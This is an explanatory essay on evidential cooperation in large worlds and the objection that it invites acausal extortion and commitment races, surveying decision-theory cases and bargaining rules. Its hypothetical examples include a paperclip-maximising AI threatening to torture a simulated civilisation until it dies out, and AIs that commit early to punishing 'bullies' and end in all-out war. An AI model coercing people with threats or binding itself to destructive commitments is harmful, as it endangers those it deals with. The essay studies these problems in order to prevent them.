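# The acausal threats objection to evidential cooperation in large worlds

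## How cooperation with distant agents is supposed to work

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that an agent should promote the values of agents it can never meet or affect. Its advocates argue that agents who reason alike tend to choose alike, so one agent's choice to help is evidence that others far away are helping too. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) gave the idea its first long treatment, under the name multiverse-wide superrationality. The acausal threats objection claims that an agent who cooperates for this reason also exposes itself to extortion by distant strangers and to a race to make binding commitments before they do.

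### A near-copy in the prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, each player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating.

Now suppose the other player is a near-copy of you, who reasons as you do and differs only in some forgotten childhood memory or in skill at basketball. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best causal consequences. Here that is defecting, because your choice has no effect on the near-copy's. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about outcomes. Here that is cooperating, because if you learned that you had cooperated, you would be almost sure that the near-copy had too, and would expect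 a payoff of about 2, compared with about 1 if you learned that you had defected.

Philosophers have not settled which rule is right, and the case for ECL depends on the answer. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave a second, smaller sum alone. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers sided with CDT and took both sums, while about 20% took only the box. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to side with CDT. Anyone certain of CDT has little reason to accept ECL.

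Critics of EDT also point to cases where following a correlation looks foolish. Suppose a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses, while the gum itself protects the throat. Chewing is then evidence that a person has the gene, even though it helps prevent abscesses. Oesterheld replies that the link between two runs of similar reasoning is of a different kind from the link between a gene and a habit it encourages. He also argues that someone who gives up gum after reading a study of this correlation and applying EDT learns little about their genes from doing so, since the reading already explains the choice.

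### Twenty players

Oesterheld's main illustration adapts a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter. Each can answer C (cooperate), which adds $2 to every other player's payoff, or D (defect), which adds $5 to their own. Nobody cares about anyone else's money, and the letter tells them that they all think in similar ways about odd problems. Each player gets 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone cooperates, but only $5 if everyone defects. A lone defector would do best, with $43, and whatever the others answer, a player earns $5 more by choosing D than C. But if the other nineteen are near-copies, a lone defection is very unlikely, and the choice is in effect between $38 and $5.

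Hofstadter called cooperating on this ground superrationality. When he ran a version of the game with friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated. Some of the six cooperated for other reasons, one because of a coin flip and another because they did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. So we can't assume that any twenty clever people will be similar in the required way.

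How much similarity is enough? Take two players, each of whom can either give the other a benefit *b* or keep a smaller sum *c*. Write P(C|C) for the probability that the other cooperates given that you do, and P(C|D) for the probability that the other cooperates given that you defect. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of P(C|C) × *b*. Defecting has an expected payoff of P(C|D) × *b* + *c*, because you keep *c* either way. Cooperating is better when

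*b* > *c* / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

With perfect correlation the denominator is 1, so any benefit larger than the cost is enough. If the other player is 80% likely to match you whatever you choose, the denominator is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the benefit must exceed 5/3 of the cost. The dilemma against the near-copy, where *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, would still meet this condition, but it would fail once the gap between the two probabilities fell to one half. The twenty-player game requires a gap of only just over 5/38, about 0.13, for each of the other players, because your choice is evidence about nineteen people at once.

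Learning what the other players will do can remove EDT's reason to cooperate. In another of Oesterheld's stories, you bring your postcard marked C to the post office, where a postal worker with an almost perfect record of predicting these games tells you that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. Your choice is now hardly any evidence about theirs, so EDT recommends changing your answer to D. Every other player hears something similar and does the same, and they all end up with about $5. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Finnveden 2023) makes the general point that people who use EDT can influence only what they have not yet learned about, so learning can reduce their influence.

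The proposed solution is updatelessness, which means acting on the policy one would have chosen before learning one's present information. Before the trip to the post office, each player would have chosen to cooperate whatever the postal worker said, and an updateless player keeps to that policy. The drawback is that the player sometimes does things that look bad at the time. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks you for $100, and on heads it pays you $10,000 if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, paying only loses you $100, but an updateless agent pays anyway. Oesterheld, who advises becoming updateless early, regards this as the right result.

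### From the letter to the universe

Oesterheld doubts that superrationality matters much between people on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. It matters more when there are very many agents. On several mainstream cosmological theories, the universe is vastly larger than the part anyone can observe, perhaps infinite, and so probably contains a great many decision-makers. Suppose 99.99% of them do not correlate with you at all on this question. If a billion others remain, and your cooperation makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, you should expect ten million more cooperators. This differs from a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous prize, because as long as the agents' decisions are mostly independent of one another, many of them will almost certainly cooperate.

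In a large world, the payoff is whatever each agent values, rather than money. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a place with little suffering left. It can do 1 more unit of good by its own values, or 100 units by the values of agents elsewhere who also care about art, science and happy lives. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art has already filled its world with interesting things and could easily relieve the suffering there. Each can do far more for the other's values than for its own. Cooperation works only if the agents care what happens in places they will never see and can make a decent guess at what the others want.

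Agents who receive help don't need to return it to the agent who helped them. Oesterheld shows this with a donation ladder, a long list of similar players who can each cooperate by giving the next player $5 or defect by giving themselves $2. Nobody can reward the player above them, so tit for tat is useless even over many rounds. But a player who does not know their position almost certainly has a predecessor who is making the same choice for the same reasons, so cooperating is evidence that the predecessor cooperates too. By the condition above, it is enough for the probability that the predecessor cooperates to be 0.4 higher if the player cooperates than if the player defects. If the players know their positions, cooperation can unravel from the top, because the first player has no predecessor and defects, the second works this out and defects, and so on, although updateless players would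 still cooperate.

Cooperation with distant agents doesn't require anyone to observe it. In ordinary cooperation, an agent benefits from how others react, so appearing to help can be as good as helping. Distant agents don't react, and an agent that only pretends to help gains evidence that similar agents are pretending too.

### One sum for everybody

Oesterheld proposes that every cooperator, acting in its own part of the universe, should maximise the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions, where a utility function is a numerical measure of how much an agent wants each outcome. The weighted-sum form comes from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that a compromise is equivalent to some weighted sum if it ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever every participant likes the first at least as much as the second.

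The argument for using the same weights everywhere is that favouring oneself is a milder form of defecting. If two agents in symmetrical positions each favour their own values slightly, each will at some point choose *x* for itself over a little more than *x* for the other, and both will end up with less than they could have had. Oesterheld is moderately confident that this generalises but has no formal proof. A shared sum is also convenient. For many value systems, the total is the sum of the good in each region, so each agent can maximise its local part without knowing what the others are doing.

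Choosing the weights is harder. If everyone's utility is scaled from 0 to 1 and added up, a millionaire must devote half her resources to a beggar's wishes for little in return, so she has no reason to join. Oesterheld prefers weights that give each participant the same expected gain. The obvious baseline for measuring that gain is the outcome with no compromise, but Oesterheld lists other candidates and leaves the matter open. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats the choice of a compromise as a bargaining problem.

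### Is this just acausal trade?

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents that cannot interact, in which each acts on a prediction of how the other responds to it. The usual example is a pair of programs that can read each other's source code, each of which cooperates if and only if the other does. The programs have to avoid an infinite regress, since the first must work out what the second does, which depends on what the first does. An agent in acausal trade acts because it predicts that the other will do something in return, whereas an agent in ECL takes its own choice as evidence that the other chooses likewise.

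A widely read FAQ, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, answers "Typically, no" to the question of whether ECL is the same as acausal trade. One reader disputed this in the comments on two grounds. First, Oesterheld's own paper allows that superrationality may be a special case of acausal trade, one in which the agents' knowledge implies the correlation directly. Second, if you are very similar to some agent X, except that you use ECL reasoning and X does not, that reasoning may itself break the correlation you meant to rely on. To be safe, you would have to ask whether the outcome of your current deliberation correlates with the outcome of X's, and answering that looks a lot like the mutual modelling of acausal trade.

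Another participant admitted being confused about the exact relationship between ECL and trade but thought they differed in practice. You could in principle do ECL with a rock, if your act were somehow evidence about whether the rock falls, but you presumably cannot trade with a rock. Unlike ECL cooperators, traders also want to verify what their partner does. The participant also said that a commitment race, in which each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to, does not make much sense for ECL alone.

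That last remark matters most for the threats objection. The reader seems right that establishing a correlation can take recursive reasoning. But an extortionist needs a victim who responds to conditional policies of the form "I will do this unless you do that", and the bare ECL argument contains no such policy. It is a separate question whether someone who accepts ECL must also respond to conditional policies.

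### Whose choices correlate with whose?

A separate worry is that ECL, even if sound, gives almost no practical advice. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who do not, and that this weakens ECL as a guide for humans, early AI systems, and probably advanced ones too.

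Some invented figures show why this would weaken the case for cooperation. Suppose your decision to help other values makes ten million strangers 1 percentage point more likely to do the same, which adds 100,000 helpers. Suppose it also makes a million agents who share your values 50 percentage points more likely to follow you, which diverts 500,000 agents from working on what you care about. For cooperation to benefit your values overall, each stranger's help must be worth more than five times what each like-minded agent gives up. A universe a thousand times larger would multiply both numbers without changing their ratio, so the sheer number of agents doesn't solve the problem.

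Jim Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* reaches a similar conclusion by considering where correlations come from. Buhler argues that for two agents' choices to correlate, they must accept the same decision theory, process evidence in similar ways, and have met compatible evidence. When agents meet all these conditions, the most likely explanation is a shared origin, which also shapes their values. For example, Alice's choice after lunch is more likely to match the one she would have made before lunch than the choice of a random believer in superrationality from another galaxy. Buhler wrote the piece in 2023 and posted it later, with a note that DiGiovanni makes the same case better.

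Oesterheld is optimistic because decision theories deal with how to pursue goals, not which goals to have. Sadists playing a donation game with payoffs in hours of torture would have the same reason to cooperate as anyone else. The FAQ adds that agents in very different circumstances may still face one common choice, whether to commit to benefiting the combined values of those they cooperate with. These points make it credible that some agents with different values correlate with you, but they don't show how strongly those agents do so compared with agents who share your values. DiGiovanni's doubt is about this comparison. Oesterheld raised a version of the problem in 2017, asking whether cooperators might form clusters according to how strongly they correlate.

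The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), one of the main places where ECL has been studied, now does less research on it. According to CLR's *Overview*, which gives no reason, the subject is not currently a research priority.

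## The objection: extortion and the race to commit

According to the objection, anyone who reasons in the way ECL requires will also respond to conditional demands, even though ECL itself involves none. The argument has five steps:

1. An agent who accepts ECL acts on non-causal reasons, such as what its choice indicates about distant agents.
2. Such an agent will also give in to some threats from agents it can never meet.
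3. Some distant agents can predict it well enough to aim a threat at it.
4. Those agents gain by threatening it.
5. So adopting ECL raises the harm the agent should expect from extortion.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument as an objection to ECL, so this section reconstructs it from arguments about other things. Decision theorists use a blackmail case against EDT, and writers on acausal bargaining worry about agents who commit too early.

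The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) illustrates the threat with a story. In 2050, a happy civilisation simulates an AI that wants only paperclips. The AI knows that some civilisations will simulate it, and it announces that it will simulate them in turn and torture them if they don't make enough paperclips. Switching off the simulation doesn't help, because something like the AI exists elsewhere. The civilisation gives in, and eventually agrees to die out so that its matter can become paperclips too.

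### A letter about termites

The usual test of whether people who act on evidence pay blackmailers is XOR Blackmail, which Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor knows whether the rumour is true and can foresee how you would respond to a letter. It sends you the letter only if exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and you will pay it $1,000, or there are termites and you won't pay. You have just received the letter, which explains all this.

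EDT recommends paying. Given that the letter is truthful, paying means you have no termites and lose only $1,000, while refusing means you have them and lose $1,000,000. But whether you have termites was settled before the letter came, and paying doesn't change it.

An updateless agent follows the policy that would have been best before the letter arrived. Suppose the chance of termites is 10%. Someone who would refuse gets the letter only if the house is infested, and expects to lose $100,000. Someone who would pay gets the letter only if the house is sound. They still have termites 10% of the time, and they pay $1,000 the other 90%, so they expect to lose $100,900. The policy affects which houses get the letter but not which houses have termites, so the updateless agent refuses.

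Levinstein and Soares get the same answer from functional decision theory (FDT), which tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure matters, including in a predictor's forecast. Their formula subtracts $1,000 from the payer's outcome even when there are termites, although an accurate predictor would not have sent the payer a letter in that case. Correcting this shrinks the difference between the two policies but doesn't change which is better.

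The case goes back to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), where the victim is an AI that has grown rich on the stock market, the bad news is a possible scandal, and the price is $100 million.

### Can EDT avoid paying, or defend it?

A common defence of EDT in cases like the chewing-gum gene is that someone who already feels the urge to chew learns nothing more about the gene by giving in to it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that this defence doesn't stop an EDT agent from paying in XOR Blackmail, and that a rule allowing only acts you would still favour once you knew you had chosen them doesn't either.

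Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, suggests another way out. If the predictor works by simulating you, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation, and this uncertainty makes ordinary decision theories behave more like updateless ones. This helps less against a predictor that uses a cruder method.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed defends EDT more directly in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), arguing that people decide better by considering what their choices reveal than what they cause. David Lewis's traditional complaint is that EDT endorses managing the news and acting like an ostrich. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, report Ahmed's reply that every standard theory is ostrich-like in some senses of the term, while in other senses not even EDT is. Ahmed prefers to reserve the term for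 manipulating your beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes you think everything is wonderful, which EDT doesn't recommend.

A defender can also point out that, among people who get the termite letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. But this comparison leaves out would-be payers who have termites, because they never get a letter.

Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but think EDT still goes wrong, and they offer a case with no exotic predictor. Captors toss a coin to decide whether to torture John. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with 90% probability if he faces torture and 10% if he doesn't. When the light is red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too, and then he forgets the round. He is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, a red light means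 a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, the light he is looking at might be the rigged one, so his estimate falls to between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore recommends paying, even though the payment only makes the light less informative. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that the case depends on disputed principles about how to update when you don't know which round you are in.

### From bad news to a real threat

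Even if a follower of EDT is wrong to pay after receiving the termite letter, the letter isn't a threat. Yudkowsky objects to the name XOR Blackmail for this reason in an entry on the *termite dilemma*. The predictor didn't put any termites in the house, and it won't add any if you refuse to pay. The case shows that a predictor can get a follower of EDT to pay for good news, which is a different weakness from giving in to extortion.

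As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes, blackmail works against a target who is rational by conventional standards. Once an ordinary extortionist has made a threat, giving in is often better than suffering the consequences, and CDT then recommends it too. So ECL could at most add exposure to extortionists who can't interact with you.

A simple calculation suggests that it does add this. Suppose complying with a distant agent's demand costs you *c*, and the harm it threatens would cost you *h*. EDT recommends complying when

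*h* × (P(harm | you refuse) − P(harm | you comply)) > *c*.

The condition for complying with a threat has the same form as the condition for cooperating. If the harm is a hundred times the cost of complying, you should comply under EDT when refusing makes the harm just over 1 percentage point more likely than complying does. CDT treats this gap as zero, because your choice has no effect on an agent that can only predict you. Someone who accepts ECL thinks that such gaps matter, so they can't dismiss this one just because the agent is far away. They can still argue that it is very small, because an extortionist's choice is linked to yours only if it has predicted you, whereas a cooperator's is linked to yours because you both reason alike.

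Updatelessness gives a better defence. If extortionists threaten only agents they expect to comply, they will leave alone anyone with a policy of refusing, so an updateless agent adopts that policy. Oesterheld recommends updatelessness to cooperators anyway, so the objection applies mainly to those who accept ECL because of plain EDT. But if enough extortionists would punish refusal regardless, complying can be the better policy even for an updateless agent.

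### Would a cooperator make threats?

Agents who follow ECL have a reason not to threaten each other. Oesterheld imagines an advanced civilisation that comes across a primitive one. The leader's advisers recommend destroying the primitive civilisation and using its resources. But most civilisations hide their strength, so nobody knows who is strongest. If the leader decides to destroy the weak, that is evidence that stronger civilisations, reasoning in the same way, will destroy the leader's own civilisation.

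The same reasoning applies to extortion. Suppose a threat would gain you 3 and cost your victim 5, and a similar agent could do the same to you. Threatening is a bad idea if it makes that agent more than 60 percentage points more likely to threaten you. If many such agents could threaten you, a much smaller increase in each one's likelihood is enough to make threatening a bad idea. Oesterheld notes, however, that if every civilisation advertised its power, the strongest would know it was safe from the others and would have no reason to be friendly unless it had precommitted to friendliness or was updateless.

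Cooperators can also refuse to help agents who don't cooperate. Oesterheld thinks this exception is safe because every cooperator knows that it will never apply to them. Stricter exceptions are risky, since an agent who looks for rules that exclude others should expect others to look for rules that exclude it. The shared sum of utility functions therefore excludes an extortionist that doesn't cooperate. This only denies the extortionist help, and doesn't prevent it from making demands and carrying out threats.

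Oesterheld advises cooperators against spending time on how others might cheat them, because similar agents would then waste time on the same worry. The advice is sensible when partners reason as you do, but it doesn't apply to extortionists who reason differently.

The arguments from correlation don't apply to an extortionist whose choices don't correlate with its victims' choices. Such an agent could model cooperators in detail but decide whether to make threats in a way quite unlike any cooperator's. Your decision to comply or refuse would correlate with its prediction of you, as in Newcomb's problem, but its decision to threaten you wouldn't correlate with any decision of yours about threatening others. So it could threaten you without getting any evidence that someone will threaten it.

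Nobody knows how common such agents are, and extortion at this distance is hard. The extortionist must care what happens where you live, and you must be able to work out what it wants and whether it would carry out the threat. If you can't tell a real threat from a bluff, the extortionist has no reason to spend resources on a real one, so you have little reason to comply. And if you know almost nothing about distant agents, then for any demand you can imagine, you can imagine another agent making the opposite one. For these reasons, hypothetical threats to torture present-day humans seem unlikely to be profitable. The reasons are weaker when the target is a much more capable agent that can build good models of others, and opposite demands may not exactly cancel out.

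### The race to commit

Committing now to refuse threats is problematic because extortionists can make commitments too. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what happens when both sides try to commit first.

The argument is about "consequentialists" in a narrow sense, meaning agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether their options result from somebody's malice. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who will probably give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect.

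In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. If neither swerves, both lose 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. A driver who sees the other throw out their steering wheel does best to swerve, so each driver wants to throw out their own wheel first. If both do so before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

Kokotajlo uses "first" to describe the order in which agents learn of commitments, rather than the order in which they make them. An agent that commits a million years after you can still be first, if you predict its commitment before you make your own. This order matters because a consequentialist gives way to whatever commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. Thinking longer might lead you to a better commitment, but you might also discover another agent's commitment before making yours. Acausal bargaining adds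 to the pressure to commit early, because the other agents are predicting your thoughts and you can't bluff.

Kokotajlo gives an example of how this ends badly. Two AIs think briefly about game theory and then commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

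The two standards can differ by a lot. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of a resource, and A can use all of them while B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, so that each has two thirds of its maximum. If A has committed to the second standard and B to the first, each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

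One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this problem and make better commitments. Kokotajlo answers that the incentive to commit early conflicts with the incentive to think first. Everyone would gain if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, that it might be harder to retaliate against than a human, and that humans do fight when no authority restrains them. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big, but thinks the stakes justify far more work on it.

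### Does ECL put agents in the race?

Kokotajlo sees becoming updateless as making many commitments at once, because an updateless policy settles in advance how you will respond to things you haven't yet learned. This makes some ECL-related advice look dangerous. Oesterheld recommends becoming updateless early, and the FAQ on ECL suggests that we might need to lock in some commitments soon, in case our acausal influence declines as we learn more. After first hearing of the idea, Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from then on, but is now glad that the resolution couldn't be binding.

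Still, the FAQ commenter seems right that commitment races make little sense for ECL alone. Committing to benefit the combined values of your partners is useful because it is evidence that similar agents make the same commitment. You gain nothing by committing before they do, since they won't back down when they learn of it. If two cooperators lock in different weights for the shared sum, they lose some of the gains from cooperation, but neither has promised to punish the other.

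The danger comes from the other commitments an agent makes at the same time. A promise to promote distant agents' values is fairly harmless. But a general updateless policy must also cover how to respond to threats and unfair offers, and an agent that adopts one before it has thought much about bargaining may bind itself to punish reasonable requests. An advocate of ECL could therefore recommend making the narrow commitment and waiting on the rest. However, waiting is risky if the agent learns of an extortionist's commitment in the meantime.

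### Delaying commitments, or not looking

A proposal called Boomerang would slow the race. All parties register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records the time of each one. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, the party that made it submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. A party that committed later can make its own decision depend on what the earlier party decides.

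Suppose Alice commits to driving straight at one second past the hour, and Bob, who hasn't seen this, does the same a second later. With a one-minute delay, Bob has time to notice the clash and submit a decision to withdraw unless Alice does. Alice keeps her commitment and gains 10, while Bob swerves and loses 20, but nobody dies. If a further rule lets them bargain, they could agree that both will stop and that Bob will publicly declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1. Alice then gets 11, and Bob loses only 1 in total.

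The proposal's author expects that getting everyone to adopt it would be the hardest part. Distant agents face a more basic difficulty, because they have no shared system and cannot establish who committed first.

The 2025 post with the paperclip story proposes that distant agents commit before modelling the other party, which they could do on their own. Before running the simulation, the civilisation in the story should have bound itself never to give in to threats and to return half of any harm it suffered. The AI would then have had nothing to gain by threatening it. According to *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, there is also no need to hurry, because the main deadline is when an agent looks at the other side's commitment, and the agent can put that off.

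The two sides might still make incompatible commitments, so the post adds a rule for sharing a pie. If each side has committed to taking 51%, each destroys anything the other takes beyond 49%, and then destroys a further half a percent for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so a small overlap makes them lose only 6% of the pie between them. Without the second part of the rule, a side could demand 70% on the off chance that the other had asked for only 30%, and lose nothing if it was wrong.

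The rule destroys much more of the resource as the overlap grows. If both sides demand 60%, each ends up with 20%. If A demands about 67 of the 100 units they have to share and B demands 50, the rule leaves A with about 33 and B with about 17, and destroys half the resource. The post's author expects superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands well enough to avoid large overlaps. That may be so, but A's and B's demands overlapped this much even though each was following a respectable theory of fairness.

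Agents may also be unable to avoid modelling each other. A day after publishing, the author put the chance that the solution works at 75% rather than higher, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately. This is a particular problem for ECL, since cooperators have to think about distant agents to work out what those agents value. They could perhaps study the agents' values without studying their commitments, but the same evidence will often bear on both.

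A few days later the author found what may be a fatal flaw. A rock is an agent that has made an ultimatum and can no longer change its mind. You might add an exception to your policy of refusal and yield to any agent that became a rock before realising you would make the exception. You seem to lose nothing by this, because it rewards only agents who weren't counting on it. But if everybody adds the exception, agents who turn themselves into rocks without thinking it through will win, and the race to commit starts again. The author still thinks the pie rule might keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

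A commenter offered a different reason to expect fair outcomes. Refusing a rock's ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, whoever made it. If unfair bargainers often turned themselves into rocks, others would learn to suspect and refuse every rock, and the trick would stop working. The author thought this might be a better account, but wondered how your refusal could influence an agent too simple to simulate you. A complex mind's decisions may be partly made of simpler algorithms, some of which the simpler agent can imagine.

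## Bargaining rules that give threats no reward

An agent that refuses every extortionist can still reward threats because of how ECL cooperators choose a compromise. They all need to pick the same one without talking, and a natural way to do this is to compare how much each of them gains. They measure these gains from a disagreement point, the outcome they assume would follow without an agreement. If agents hurt each other in that outcome, threats shape the compromise even though nobody has threatened anyone.

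Treutlein considers two disagreement points. One is the ordinary equilibrium, in which each agent pursues only its own values in its own universe. The other is the threat point, which John Nash proposed in 1953. Each player first names the action it will take if negotiations fail, and the players then receive the Nash bargaining solution calculated from those actions. So each player names the action that most improves its bargaining position, even if it would hate to carry that action out.

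### A threat that nobody makes

Treutlein thinks coercion should not matter to ECL, since nobody makes explicit threats. But nobody bargains in ECL either. Treutlein still models it with bargaining theory because cooperators have to guess which compromise similar agents will choose, and a solution that follows from a few plausible axioms is a good guess. Nash supported the threat point with axioms too, so threats might matter for the same reason that bargaining theory does.

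One of Treutlein's examples shows how much depends on this. It is a prisoner's dilemma in which one player, the threatener, has an extra action that hurts the other player, the target. The target's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Threatener cooperates | Threatener defects | Threatener punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target cooperates** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Target defects** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

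With no compromise, both players defect and get 3. Punishing a target that defects would lower the threatener's payoff by 1 and the target's by 6, so the threatener would never do it for its own sake.

The efficient compromises lie on two straight lines. If the target gets *x*, the threatener gets 6 − *x*/2 on the line from (2, 5) to (4, 4), and 12 − 2*x* on the line from (4, 4) to (5, 2). The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains over (3, 3). On the first line this product is (*x* − 3)(3 − *x*/2), which rises until *x* = 4. On the second it is (*x* − 3)(9 − 2*x*), which falls from *x* = 4 onwards. So the Nash solution is (4, 4).

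The threat point is (−3, 2), where the threatener punishes and the target defects. Measured from there, the product on the first line is (*x* + 3)(4 − *x*/2), which is largest at *x* = 2.5. The Nash solution is now (2.5, 4.75), and the target does worse than it would with no compromise. (Treutlein prints this result as (5.5, 2.75), which is the gain over the threat point.) ECL cooperators are supposed to maximize a shared weighted sum of their utilities. Equal weights give (4, 4), while the coerced outcome is optimal only if the threatener's utility counts twice as much as the target's.

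The example doesn't quite fit agents in separate universes, where the good that one agent does for another shouldn't depend on what the other is doing. Here, though, the target's cooperation is worth 2 to the threatener in the first two columns but nothing in the third. Changing the payoffs (−4, 2) to (−4, 4) fixes this without changing either bargaining result.

Treutlein tests whether evidential reasoners could settle on the coerced outcome by using dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A dependency equilibrium is a shared belief about what everyone will do, in which any action a player might take has at least as high an expected payoff as the player's alternatives. Each expected payoff takes into account what the player's action indicates about what the others will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium if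 each player believes that the other will match its choice.

The coerced outcome also qualifies. If the target believes the threatener will punish it for departing from the compromise, it expects −3 at best from departing, so it prefers the 2.5 it gets from the compromise. If the threatener believes the target will defect in response to its own departure, it expects 3 at best from departing, so it prefers the compromise's 4.75. The target gives way because it expects punishment otherwise, even though neither party has sent the other a threat.

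However, Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for everyone as the ordinary equilibrium passes this test, including (4, 4). So evidential reasoners could consistently believe in a coerced compromise, but passing the test is no reason to think they would choose it over a fairer one. Treutlein also questions the threat point because it requires players to commit to actions they would rather not take, and because it seems reasonable for a rational agent to ignore such commitments when working out what it stands to gain.

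Measuring from the ordinary equilibrium, the obvious alternative, can produce compromises that some players will reject. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players who each pursue their own values get 5, 5 and 15. The first two also share a goal, and by pursuing it together they can get 8 each, which leaves the third with 5. No possible outcome gives the pair 8 each and the third player 15, so the pair will reject any compromise that guarantees the third player 15.

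The pair aren't threatening anyone, since they only stop doing something that happened to help the third player. Treutlein suggests a different baseline, which is the best a player could do alone if the others, without using threats, made whatever efficient compromises were worst for that player. In the example, this lowers the third player's baseline from 15 to 5. But as Treutlein notes, whether something counts as extortion or fair trade depends on which outcome is treated as the default, so a rule against rewarding threats also needs an account of defaults.

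### Accepting unfair demands some of the time

Suppose two players have $10 to divide, and one demands $6, saying that otherwise neither will get anything. Yudkowsky discussed this case in a reply to Kokotajlo's argument about commitment races. He considers $5 fair, so he would accept the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander's expected payoff is slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so asking for $5 would have been better. Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help, because the acceptance probability depends only on the size of the demand.

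The policy also costs the refuser money. Accepting for certain would bring $4, while accepting five times in six brings about $3.33 on average. Against a demand for $9, the refuser must accept with a probability just below 5/9, and so expects about 56 cents instead of $1. The refuser loses this money only when somebody makes an unfair demand despite the policy, and loses less than by refusing every unfair demand, which would bring nothing.

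Yudkowsky set out the principle earlier, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. You may accept less than your fair share, but only if the other side also gets less than what you consider its fair share. Suppose you think 12 each is fair, the other player thinks 11 for you and 13 for them is fair, and you will get 8 each if you can't agree. If you accept 11 for you and 13 for them, you reward people for having self-serving ideas of fairness. But you can safely accept something like 10 for you and 11 for them, because the other player would have done better by agreeing to 12 each.

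One reader suggested a more generous version, in which each player gets the share the other considers fair for them. You would get 11 and the other player 12, so less would be wasted. Another reader objected that the other player then loses nothing by insisting on a smaller share for you, so someone indifferent or slightly spiteful might as well do so. Under Yudkowsky's version, the other player always loses at least a little by moving further from your idea of fairness.

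Probabilistic refusal lowers the refuser's payoff much more when the other side punishes a refusal. Suppose the target in Treutlein's example regards (4, 4) as fair. If the threatener demands (2.5, 4.75) and will punish a refusal, the target must accept with probability 8/11 to keep the threatener's average down to 4. The target then averages 8/11 × 2.5 − 3/11 × 3 = 1, compared with 2.5 for giving in. So the target does much worse than by giving in if it meets a threatener that doesn't foresee this policy or doesn't care.

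Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, replied that Yudkowsky had only described what he would do in one game. Dai didn't know how to generalise the reasoning or build it into a decision theory, even informally, and said that everyone who had worked on the problem seemed to have got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he couldn't solve, and said he had been describing properties a solution should have.

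*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) partially generalises Yudkowsky's principle to any number of players. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, and the procedure picks an efficient outcome from those in every player's set. The post proves that such an outcome always exists if the sets meet a technical condition. Roughly, each player must always have some unexploited response to whatever the others do, and its unexploited responses must vary smoothly with their actions.

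In one of its examples, two players would get 1 each by cooperating fully, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. Each also insists that for every unit it falls short of 1.1, the other must lose a further 0.1. The best outcome that both accept gives them about 0.77 each, so they lose a bit less than a quarter of what full cooperation would give them because their ideas of fairness conflict.

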